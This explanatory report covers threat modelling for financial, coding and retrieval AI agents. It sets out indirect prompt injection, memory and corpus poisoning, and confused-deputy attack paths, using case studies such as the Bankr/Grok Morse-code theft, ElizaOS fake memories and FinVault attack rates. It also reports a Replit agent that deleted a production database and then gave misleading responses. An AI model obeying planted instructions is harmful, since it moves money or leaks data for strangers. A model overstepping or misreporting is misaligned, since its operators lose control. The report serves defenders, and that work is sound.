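# Threat modelling for financial, coding and retrieval-augmented AI agents: where attacks concentrate in each use case

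## What a threat model of an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out actions through tools. Companies use agents to pay invoices, write and test software, and answer staff questions from internal documents. Some chain several agents together, each doing part of a longer job. A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting in a system, who might attack it, how they could get in and what would stop them. Security engineers used threat models long before language models existed, and the basic procedure also applies to agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, reduces the procedure to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether it did that well enough.

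*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that "agent" has no agreed definition. One short definition, "models using tools in a loop", comes from Hannah Moran of the AI developer Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025). The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools and some discretion over what to do with them. Tools are central to both definitions and also to the security problem. If a chatbot misreads a web page, it produces a bad paragraph, but an agent with tools may send an email because of the same mistake.

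### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an employee who asks an agent to submit her receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and amount, assigns a category and files the claim through the company's expense system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks her whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. She agrees, and the agent reads the policy, adjusts its plan and continues. Agents repeat this cycle of reading, planning, calling a tool and reading the result until the job is done or they need input from a person.

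An agent's model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

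The harness only adds to this text until space runs short and it has to condense the record. When the agent resubmits the hotel charge, a single prompt therefore contains the company's rules, the employee's request, the text of the hotel's invoice, an error message and the expense policy. At least three parties wrote these passages, and the employee wrote only the request.

### The basic vocabulary

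An *asset* is anything an attacker could gain or damage. Here the assets include the company's money, the employee's login to the expense system, every other file on the shared drive and the correctness of the claim itself. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to list assets before considering attacks, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as correctness and users' trust. Correctness needs protection because in some settings the attacker only wants the agent to give a wrong answer.

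An *entry point* is any place where text or data written by someone else reaches the agent. The hotel's invoice is one, and so is the policy document, because anyone who can edit files on the shared drive could have changed it. Error messages are also entry points, although developers may not think of them as outside text.

A *trust boundary* is a line in the system where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) singles out two that every agent has. The first is where outside content enters the model's prompt, as when the agent reads the invoice. The second is where the model's output becomes a command to real software, as when the agent files the claim. At the second boundary, the paper recommends treating the model as an "untrusted code generator", whose output the surrounding system must check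 before anything runs. This precaution makes sense even for a model that the company chose itself, because whatever the model has read may already have influenced its output.

A *consequential action* is a step with effects outside the conversation, such as filing the claim or sending an email. Reading the expense policy has no such effect, but it puts an internal document into the prompt, and a later action could send that document outside the company.

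The two remaining terms are easy to confuse. An *attack vector* is the kind of opening an attacker uses, such as a planted document or a malicious software package. An *attack path* is the whole chain from an entry point to a harmful action or a false answer. Suppose an intruder in the hotel's billing system adds a line to the invoice that asks any AI reading it for confidential files. The vector is the planted text, and the path is the whole sequence in which the agent reads the invoice, treats the line as part of its job, searches the shared drive and emails a file to a stranger. Security engineers call this last step *exfiltration*, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

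The attack needs every link in that path, so it fails if the agent cannot read the shared drive or has no way to send data out, such as an email tool. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw such paths as graphs, from the attacker's first foothold to the damaged asset, so that a team can see which links most need protection. To draw one, the team first lists who can write to the agent and what the agent can do.

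### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The planted line in the invoice is an *indirect prompt injection*, meaning instructions hidden in content that the agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. In a *direct prompt injection*, a user types the instructions to make the agent break the rules of its operator, the company that deploys it. For example, the company may have told the agent to flag every expense above a hundred dollars, and the employee may try to talk it out of doing so. The attacker is then the user, who can be identified by her login and name. In an indirect injection, the user is usually a victim and may never see the injected text.

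In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of indirect prompt injection. They pointed out that when an application fetches outside text, anyone who can place text where the application will find it can influence the model without having access to the application. An attacker can put the text on a public web page that a search may retrieve, or email it to an assistant that reads the inbox. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

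They also described a case that is harder to classify, in which the attacker gets an innocent user to copy a passage from a website and paste it into the chat. A threat model should probably group this with the indirect attacks, because who wrote the text matters more than who entered it. Terms for these attacks vary. NIST, for example, uses "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that cause an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

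An injection gives the attacker no new powers over the company's systems, only the use of the agent's existing ones. The intruder at the hotel has no right to open the shared drive, but the agent can open it because it works with the employee's permissions. A program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority is called a *confused deputy*, a term that predates language models. The agent's permissions belong in a threat model alongside the attacker's skills because those permissions limit what a successful injection can do.

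### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which engineers have largely fixed. A visitor to a website could type database commands into a form field, and a carelessly built site would run them. The fix was to send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database would never interpret the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The recruiter regards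 the job description as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model processes both as text that affects its prediction of the next token.

Developers do label the parts of a prompt. According to Bolin, each item in Codex's initial prompt has a role, and system messages take priority over developer messages, which take priority over user messages. Some developers also train their models to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. But a label is still only one more input that the model weighs along with the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes this weakness to models' tendency to judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers labels, delimiters and written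 warnings useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

It is debatable whether this weakness is permanent. David C thinks there is a good chance that engineers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Some researchers are trying to reduce the weakness by changing the model. An ordinary model converts a word into the same internal numbers whether the word appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers for data, so that the model represents instructions and data differently from its first layer onward. This is meant to make it easier for the model to ignore planted instructions, but it does not provide the guarantee that a database engine does.

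Separating instructions from data is hard even to define precisely. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) offers a formal definition and a way to estimate separation without access to a model's internals, but only for models that answer a single prompt. Agents are a harder case because they repeat their loop many times and reread their own earlier steps.

Models sometimes ignore planted instructions, and how often they do so depends on the model, the attack and the test. An operator cannot count on this in any given case, so those writing a threat model should assume that some injection will get through and work out what could happen next.

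### Retrieval, memory and outside tools

Three common components add entry points to the basic loop.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) means answering a question by first fetching relevant passages from a document collection and giving them to the model. The system converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly captures what it is about, does the same with the question, and adds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's to the prompt. Anyone who can add or edit documents in the collection can attempt *corpus poisoning*, which means planting or altering documents so that the system picks them. A planted document doesn't need to contain an instruction, since a plausible false statement may be enough.

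*Memory* is what an agent keeps of its earlier work. Short-term memory lasts for one session. Long-term memory persists between sessions as stored notes, such as that the employee prefers aisle seats or that a supplier has changed its bank. In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets a false entry into those notes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the agent may act on that entry long after the original source is gone, which makes the cause hard to trace.

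The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. A company that wants its agent to read a calendar or look up the weather can plug in an MCP server, the program that provides the tool, instead of writing a connection from scratch. Each tool's description and output go into the agent's prompt, so whoever runs the server can add text to that prompt. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

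### Four settings

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little inside a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. Because access differs systematically with an agent's job, the question is where attacks concentrate when money, code, the truth of an answer or the conduct of other agents is at stake, and which controls fit each case.

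Payment and trading agents read invoices, supplier emails, product pages and market news. They can send money, place orders or change a payee's details. An attacker may not need to control the agent, because altering one field, such as an account number, can redirect an otherwise legitimate payment.

A coding agent reads source code, bug reports, documentation and error logs, much of it written by strangers, and it can edit files, install packages and run commands. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a user who asks an agent to set up a popular open-source project on her machine. The agent downloads the project and reads its introductory file. If an attacker has planted an instruction in that file, the agent may run it as a command. The command can do whatever the account it runs under allows, and a developer's account often holds passwords and access keys.

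Retrieval systems draw on internal wikis, support tickets, contracts or the open web, and many can only answer questions. NIST excluded such systems from its request for information on agent security unless they also act autonomously. That is reasonable for an agency concerned with software that changes things in the world, but a threat model must also cover systems that only answer. Someone who relies on a false answer may take the action the attacker wanted, and an answer can disclose a document the user has no right to see.

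In a multi-agent pipeline, an *orchestrator* (an agent or an ordinary program) divides a task among other agents and combines their results. The agents read one another's messages as well as outside material, and the pipeline can do anything that any one of its agents can do. For example, an agent that browses the web may have no payment tool, but its summary can reach an agent that has one. Each message between agents is an entry point and crosses a trust boundary, which a team can easily overlook because the same company runs both agents.

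## Mapping an agent: who can write to it and what it can do

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles expense claims. Employees email claims to a shared mailbox with receipts attached. The agent reads each email, checks the claim against the expense policy, looks up the employee's bank account in the personnel system, pays the claim and replies to the sender. A clerk reviews anything unusual. The agent keeps notes between sessions, for example that the sales team is at a trade fair until Friday. OWASP includes a similar agent among its example threat models, and this system is small enough to map completely.

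### The five steps of a map

The team starts by listing the assets, which here are the company's money, the employees' bank details, the agent's logins and the accuracy of the accounts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the computing budget and the log of the agent's actions, which are easier to forget. An attacker can run up a large bill by making the agent repeat expensive operations, and may want to alter the log after an attack.

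The second step is to list every party who can write text that the agent reads. For the expense agent the list looks like this:

| Text the agent reads | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Emails to the shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Receipts | The merchant, and the employee who attaches them |
| Expense policy | Anyone with editing rights to the file |
| Personnel records | Personnel staff, and employees who update their own details |
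| Descriptions and output of the payment tool | The tool's supplier |
| The agent's notes | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose email it has summarised |
| Standing instructions | The developers |

Teams are probably most likely to make a mistake in the row for the agent's notes. The notes look like internal data because the agent wrote them, but their content may come from a stranger's email. For each row, the relevant author is whoever first wrote the text, however many systems have copied it since.

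Third, the team lists the consequential actions the agent can take and the credentials it uses to take them. The expense agent can pay a claim, send an email and save a note. For each action, the team records everything the credential permits, which is often more than the job requires. If the agent's login to the personnel system gives access to every record, the team has to assume that an attacker could reach them all, even though a claim needs only one account number. OWASP points out that agents often work through machine accounts and access keys, which may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session.

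Credentials can also move between agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff, and an attacker then gets that agent to delete a private project. A list of the credentials each agent is supposed to hold would not show this path.

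The fourth step is to mark the trust boundaries. Every agent has two, at the prompt and at the tools. The expense agent has a third where it saves a note, because text saved from today's email can influence next month's decisions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend identifying the *trusted computing base*, the components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. They include in this base the model and its standing instructions, the software that runs the tools and enforces limits on them, the store of credentials, and the software that indexes internal documents. Outside content and tool output are not part of it, even when they come from a reputable supplier.

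Finally, the team traces each path from untrusted text to a consequential action, noting what the attacker does at each step and what must be true for that step to work. One path begins with an outsider who emails a claim containing a planted instruction. The agent reads it, looks up the bank details of several employees and sends them in its reply. The attack works only if the mailbox accepts outside mail, the agent's personnel login gives access to more than one employee's record and the agent is allowed to reply to outside addresses.

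OWASP's example includes a slower attack that the team could easily overlook. An attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims, which the agent flags at first but later accepts as normal because it has learned from the earlier ones. The attack works through the agent's memory, and no single email contains an instruction.

### Who the adversaries are

The defence for each path depends on who starts it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe five kinds of adversary. An outside user has no special access and just sends the agent messages, like a stranger who emails a false claim. An author of content may never contact the agent. For example, a hotel could print an instruction on its receipts without knowing which company's software will read them. Rejecting mail from outside senders would stop the stranger but not the hotel's instruction, because an employee would still forward the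 receipt in good faith.

A supplier of a component, such as the payment tool, can build in a hidden function that a trigger activates. An insider can edit the expense policy or switch off the logs, and may do so by mistake. The fifth adversary has taken over a service that the agent relies on. For example, someone who controls the personnel system can make it return the wrong bank account, and the agent will then pay a thief even though it follows its instructions correctly.

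A map also needs an entry for an agent that exceeds its authority with no attacker present. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live production database. According to Sotiropoulos, the agent was carrying out a maintenance task it had invented, and it then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. OWASP's threat table covers such cases, which it describes as arising "without direct malicious input", but OWASP's expense example illustrates the same threat with an attacker who exploits the agent's processing targets. A team that copied the example could have no entry for an agent that approves claims without receipts because someone told it to clear the backlog by Friday. Tracing untrusted text will not reveal that risk, so the team has to go back to the list of actions and ask what the worst use of each credential would be.

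### Published methods and when each one helps

Several published methods can help a team to fill in its map. The oldest is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a security consultancy's blog post. The team takes each component in turn and considers six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing means posing as someone else, as when an email appears to come from the finance director.
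- Tampering means altering data, such as the amount on a receipt.
- Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because no record proves it. If the logs do not connect payments to emails, nobody can show which email caused a payment.
- Information disclosure means revealing data to someone with no right to it.
- Denial of service means making the system unavailable, perhaps by flooding the mailbox with claims.
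- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that one should not have, as when an outsider gets the agent to make a payment.

STRIDE is more useful for the conventional software around the model, such as the mailbox and the payment system, than for the agent itself. Bishop Fox notes that the method assumes each component has one role, whereas an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, adds that STRIDE is too narrow to cover poisoned data and autonomous behaviour. This slightly overstates the problem, since altering the expense policy is tampering whether a person or a model reads it. But the six categories describe the results of attacks, so a team that has never heard of indirect prompt injection will not learn from them that text in a receipt can trigger a payment.

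OWASP's more specific taxonomy, in its December 2025 version, lists 17 threats to agents, grouped under six questions so that a team can skip the groups that do not apply. The questions are whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. The expense team would answer yes to the first five and no to the last, so it could skip the threats about messages between agents. OWASP covers poisoned document collections in detail in its separate guidance on language-model applications, so a team whose system only answers questions should start there.

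The shorter *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, also from December 2025, suits briefings and a final check for gaps. Its entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. In the list's launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that these "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident or a demonstrated attack for every entry except identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and exploitation of people's trust.

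The categories also overlap. In the launch post, the deletion at Replit is an example of a rogue agent, and a malicious instruction slipped into Amazon's Q coding assistant is an example of tool misuse. OWASP's taxonomy, updated the same month, places both under supply-chain attacks. A team doesn't need to spend long choosing a label, but it has reason to be wary of any count of incidents by category.

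MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the system into seven layers. From the bottom up, these are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The team looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers, before estimating risks and choosing controls. This division suits a large organisation where different groups run the servers, the data and the agents, because each group can examine the part it knows. It is probably more work than the expense agent needs. OWASP recommends that teams consider MAESTRO's extensions for agents, but warns that formal methods can deter newcomers and that MAESTRO also covers many threats that are not specific to agents.

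The seven layers may soon be out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which went out for open peer review in June 2026, has ten layers in three domains. The Alliance's companion paper on agent architecture, *AI Agents* (2026), puts infrastructure and knowledge in the first domain, the agent's actions and environment in the second, and governance in the third.

### Does checking components one by one miss the real attacks?

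Critics of STRIDE often say that a team can examine every component, find only minor problems and still miss a serious attack that runs through several components. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) tried to show this with a program that scans source code for threats. They ran it on a sample assistant that could execute commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and nine threats.

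In four of the nine findings, all medium-severity, data passed from one component to another without any check. Leath and Huang argue that a team would often put off fixing problems like these. But together they formed an open route from a user's message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and send data out, with no permission check between the model and the tools. The assistant also stored its conversations, so one successful injection could affect later ones.

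This is a useful illustration but weak evidence for MAESTRO in particular. Huang created the framework, and he and Leath describe building it into the scanner, so they are not neutral. They also did not compare their result with that of a team that used STRIDE and then traced the paths. The scanner only reads code, so it shows that a route exists but not how often a model would follow a planted instruction along it.

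The criticism itself is better supported. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe attacks in which one tool prepares the ground for another, and note that the individual steps can look harmless. OWASP similarly warns that agents can combine tools in ways that get around the limits on each. The expense agent, for example, is allowed to look up bank details and to reply to emails. A reviewer who considered either permission alone would see an ordinary part of its job, and would find the leak only by asking whether the result of the lookup can end up in the reply.

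A team can make this mistake with any of the methods. In Huang's procedure, the team looks for threats that cross layers in a separate step after examining each layer, so a team that stopped before that step would have the same gap. A team that uses STRIDE and then traces every path would find the leak. A team should trace every path whichever list of threats it prefers.

### Two quick screens

Full tracing takes time, and two rules of thumb from 2025 help a team decide where to start. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, as the expense agent does, an attacker's text can direct it to find the data and send it to the attacker. Willison later described a demonstration by the security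 firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in which a web page with instructions in tiny type led the agent to collect credentials and code, then leak them by visiting a malicious site.

The trifecta tests for data theft, so it misses attacks that work without any data leaving. If the company removed the agent's access to personnel records and its ability to send email, the agent would pass the test, but a false invoice could still make it pay the wrong person.

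Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers more of these cases. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The stripped-down expense agent exceeds this limit because it reads outside invoices, has access to the payment system and can move money.

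Some harmful combinations still pass the test. An agent that reads untrusted text and private data but takes no action can mislead a user into taking a harmful one. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a planted instruction makes an assistant display an attacker's bank details in place of a supplier's, and the user transfers the money. An agent with sensitive access and the power to change things, but no untrusted input, can delete a database that nobody asked it to delete. The test also covers only one session, so a poisoned note can carry a stranger's words into a later session that appears to contain only trusted text. Even an agent that fails the test and gets a human supervisor may not be safe. OWASP describes an attacker who sends reviewers thousands of minor requests until they approve a fraudulent one without looking.

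### Measuring the distance to a privileged action

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a number that summarises part of the map. In their graphs an arrow means that one element can influence another, and *privilege-escalation distance* (PED) is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action:

PED = the minimum of dist(u, π) over every untrusted input u and every privileged action π

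Here dist(u, π) is the smallest number of arrows from u to π. A privileged action is one that uses authority the attacker lacks, such as a payment from the company's account. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count each arrow as one unless the team specifies otherwise, and take a higher number to mean more barriers to an attack.

In the expense agent, three arrows lead from an incoming email to a payment: the email enters the prompt, the prompt influences the tool call that the model proposes, and the proposed call triggers the payment. An outgoing email is also three arrows away, so the PED is 3. Suppose the company adds a policy check, an ordinary program that examines each proposed payment before it goes through. The route to a payment grows to four arrows, but the route to an outgoing email is still three. Because the PED is a minimum, it stays at 3 until the company also puts a check in front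 of outgoing emails.

| Design | Arrows to a payment | Arrows to an outgoing email | PED |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Check on payments only | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Checks on payments and emails | 4 | 4 | 4 |

PED is flawed because it counts barriers without measuring their strength. One payment check might reject only claims above 10,000 dollars. Another might allow payment only into the account that the employee registered when she joined. If a stranger emails a false claim for 400 dollars with a new account number, the first check lets it through and the second stops it, but both designs score 4. A design whose check approved everything would also score 4. The company could raise the score without changing the system by drawing the model as two boxes instead of one.

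The definition lets a team give stronger checks more weight, but the result would then depend on the team's guesses about their strength. PED is more useful for noticing changes to one system than for comparing two. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker gets an assistant to leak private data through a calendar invitation. If a developer later gives the expense agent a calendar tool and forgets to put a check in front of it, the PED falls from 4 back to 3, and the team can see that the new tool has opened a shorter route.

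## Payment and trading agents: how untrusted text becomes a transaction

Other financial agents have much wider discretion than the expense agent, which pays known employees under a written policy. They shop, rebalance investments or trade cryptocurrency, and some control the account that holds the money. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At level 0 the agent gives advice and people act on it. At level 1 it can carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At level 2 it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review its work periodically. At level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. From level 2 upward nobody approves each payment, so an attack may go unnoticed until money is missing.

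### What these agents hold, read and do

The obvious asset is the account balance, but the credentials that move it can be worth more, because a thief who has them can wait until the account fills up. On a blockchain, the shared public ledger behind a cryptocurrency, the credential is a private key, a secret number that signs transactions and gives anyone who knows it control of the wallet. An agent inside a bank or an insurer can also open customer records, which an attacker may want even if no money moves.

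A trading agent may read social media posts for clues about prices, as well as messages, product pages and market news. Blockchain data is a less obvious entry point. The creator of a token (a unit of value recorded on a blockchain) chooses its name and description, and the sender of a payment can attach a memo. Mao and colleagues warn that any of these fields can contain an injection. A stranger might therefore get text to an agent by sending it a payment worth less than a cent. Price feeds and the agent's own memory are also entry points.

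Transfers and trades are obviously consequential, but teams can easily overlook approvals. On Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, a wallet's owner can authorise another program to withdraw tokens later. No tokens leave the wallet when the agent grants the approval, so a team that monitors only outgoing payments may not notice the attack until the withdrawal.

### Why finality matters

If an agent pays a fraudulent online shop by card, the cardholder can dispute the charge, and the bank may reverse the payment and recover the money from the shop's side. This process is slow and can fail, but a blockchain transfer usually has no institution behind it with the power to undo the payment. Once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, recovery depends on counterparties, public pressure or law enforcement, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a news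 report from May 2026.

This affects which controls are worth having. An alert ten minutes after a card payment may still save the money, but the company has to catch a mistaken blockchain payment before the wallet signs it.

### Text that triggers a transfer

In the shortest attack, a stranger's message leads directly to a payment. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* using ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. At the time, ElizaOS bots managed more than 25 million dollars in total. The researchers gave a bot an account on the social network X and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to post and engage with replies. One reply asked the bot to send a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, to another account. The bot sent it, first on a practice network where the coins have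 no value, and again when the researchers repeated the request on the main network with real money.

ElizaOS kept the wallet's private key hidden from the model in a separate plugin, which signed the transactions. But the model's output determined when the plugin was called, so the attacker could spend the money without stealing the key. Hiding credentials from a model is still worthwhile because it limits the theft to what the plugin can do while the agent is running.

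Patlan and colleagues then put the text of replies inside markers and told the model to treat anything between them as data, which stopped the simple attack.

### The Bankr theft of May 2026

A larger theft followed a similar path through two systems. Bankr lets people send and trade tokens by posting on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belongs to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

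The danger was already known from an incident in March 2025, when Grok's wallet was collecting trading fees from DRB, a token that Bankr had launched after a conversation with Grok. A user persuaded Grok to transfer about 4 ether of those fees, according to the crypto newsletter Bankless. Bankr responded by ignoring Grok's posts. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, told the news site ForkLog that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet".

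Bankr later rewrote its agent and did not carry the block over. In May 2026 an attacker took advantage of this in four steps, which CryptoSlate reconstructed from posts and transaction records:

1. Grok's wallet acquired a Bankr membership token, which reportedly expanded what the wallet could transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker sent it as a gift.
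2. The attacker posted a message to Grok on X that reportedly contained a payment instruction in Morse code. The attacker later deleted the post, so this detail rests on what other users wrote about it.
3. Grok decoded the message and replied in public, in plain English, with Bankr's bot tagged in the reply.
4. Bankr's bot read the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB to the attacker.

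CryptoSlate valued the tokens at $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker moved them to a second wallet, sold them and deleted the X profile within minutes.

Bankr's statement accurately blames a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction, but Bankr's own failure was more serious. It treated the account that posted the order as the source of the order. A stranger had written the order as a puzzle, and Grok had only decoded it, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. Bankr also says that it holds no keys to the wallet, but its bot could still trigger the transfer, much as the ElizaOS model could spend money from a wallet whose key it was never given.

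If BeInCrypto is right, an outsider increased the wallet's permissions by sending it the membership token, and nobody on the receiving side had to accept. A map that listed only the text Grok could read would have missed this step, so teams should also ask who can change an agent's permissions.

Bankr has since restored a stricter block on Grok's account and pointed account owners to optional controls, such as restricted access keys and a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. The block covers only Grok, so another chatbot that posts on X could presumably relay an order in the same way. The optional controls help only if someone manages the wallet, and according to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI managed this one.

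The attacker returned about 80 percent of the money. A group representing DRB holders calls the incident theft and says he offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details. Some reports describe the remaining 20 percent as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The holders recovered most of the money because they could identify the attacker, which they could not have counted on.

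### The AIXBT theft: a break-in at the control panel

A different kind of attack can look much the same in news reports. On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an automated account that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth roughly 100,000 dollars. The AI Incident Database's *RXBT* page reports allegations that an attacker got into the system's dashboard at 2 a.m. and queued two prompts telling the agent to transfer funds.

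The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) attributes the theft to "malicious prompting" in its summary, but quotes the account's maintainer as saying that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". These descriptions can both be true, because the attacker sent prompts through the channel that the operators used, so the agent had no basis for rejecting them. The Block also leaves open the possibility that the incident was a scam.

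If the maintainer's account is right, a model that resisted every planted instruction would still have made the transfer. The remedies would be standard protections for an administrator's account, such as stronger login checks and a second approval for large transfers. The team responded by pausing the dashboard and moving its keys. Bankr had a different problem, since its attacker used no stolen login and wrote only public posts.

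### When the customer is the attacker

In a bank or an insurance company, the person using the agent may be trying to cheat it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with 31 scenarios based on real regulatory violations in lending, insurance, securities, payments, compliance and risk management. In each scenario, the agent works in a sandbox with permission checks, an audit log and a database that the agent can change. The test can therefore check both what the agent wrote and what happened in the business records, such as whether the agent approved a loan it should have refused.

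The scenarios contain 107 planted vulnerabilities. About a third involve breaking a regulation, and the rest cover fraudulent approvals, bypassed permissions, leaked information and evasion of the audit log. Yang and colleagues attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 legitimate requests to measure false alarms. Two techniques tried to override the agent's instructions directly. Four came from the literature on jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) and included role play and encoded text. In the last two, the attacker posed as someone in authority or made an emotional appeal, as in ordinary fraud.

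With no added defence, average attack success rates for the ten models ranged from 6.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These averages understate the risk, because a real fraudster who fails with one technique can try another. Yang and colleagues also measured the share of vulnerabilities that at least one of the eight techniques could exploit. That share was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 21 percent, compared with 26 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 percent for Qwen3-Max. A company choosing a model for a customer-facing job should probably give more weight to the second measure.

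Persuasion generally worked better than disguise, and encoded text was the least successful technique against six of the ten models. The Bankr case doesn't contradict this, because Grok decoded the Morse code and Bankr's bot, which controlled the funds, received plain English.

*FinVault* also reports that insurance is the most vulnerable line of business, since claims involve more discretion than credit decisions. That explanation is plausible, but attacks succeeded most often in insurance for only three of the ten models, and for Google's Gemini they succeeded least often there. The categories are also doubtful, because the paper lists an insurance-claims reviewer under credit and a reviewer of cross-border bank transfers under securities.

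The researchers tested three guard models, which are separate models that screen requests for attacks:

| Guard model | Attacks it flagged | Legitimate requests it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 4 | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22% | 12% |

LLaMA Guard 3 flagged honest customers more often than attackers. Even LLaMA Guard 4 would be hard to use in practice. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were attacks, it would catch about 6 and raise about 296 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in fifty would be real. Both are general-purpose guards, and a guard trained on a bank's own cases might do better.

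All the attacks in *FinVault* come from the user, so they are direct injections. The results are weak evidence of how the same models would respond to an instruction hidden in an invoice or a web page.

### False memories that redirect a later payment

Patlan and colleagues noticed that the warnings in the ElizaOS bot's prompt, which had protected it from a hostile reply, stopped working if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer. The bot would then accept a malicious request on X. ElizaOS stored its conversations in a database and added past exchanges to later prompts, so a new request to send money resembled the earlier legitimate one.

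An attacker can create that history. ElizaOS kept one memory shared across all its users and connected platforms. On Discord, the researchers sent the bot a message with a made-up record of earlier exchanges placed between ordinary questions. The bot answered only the last question, about flowers, but saved the whole message. When someone on X later asked the bot for a transfer, it retrieved the false record and sent the money to the attacker's address, again on a test network.

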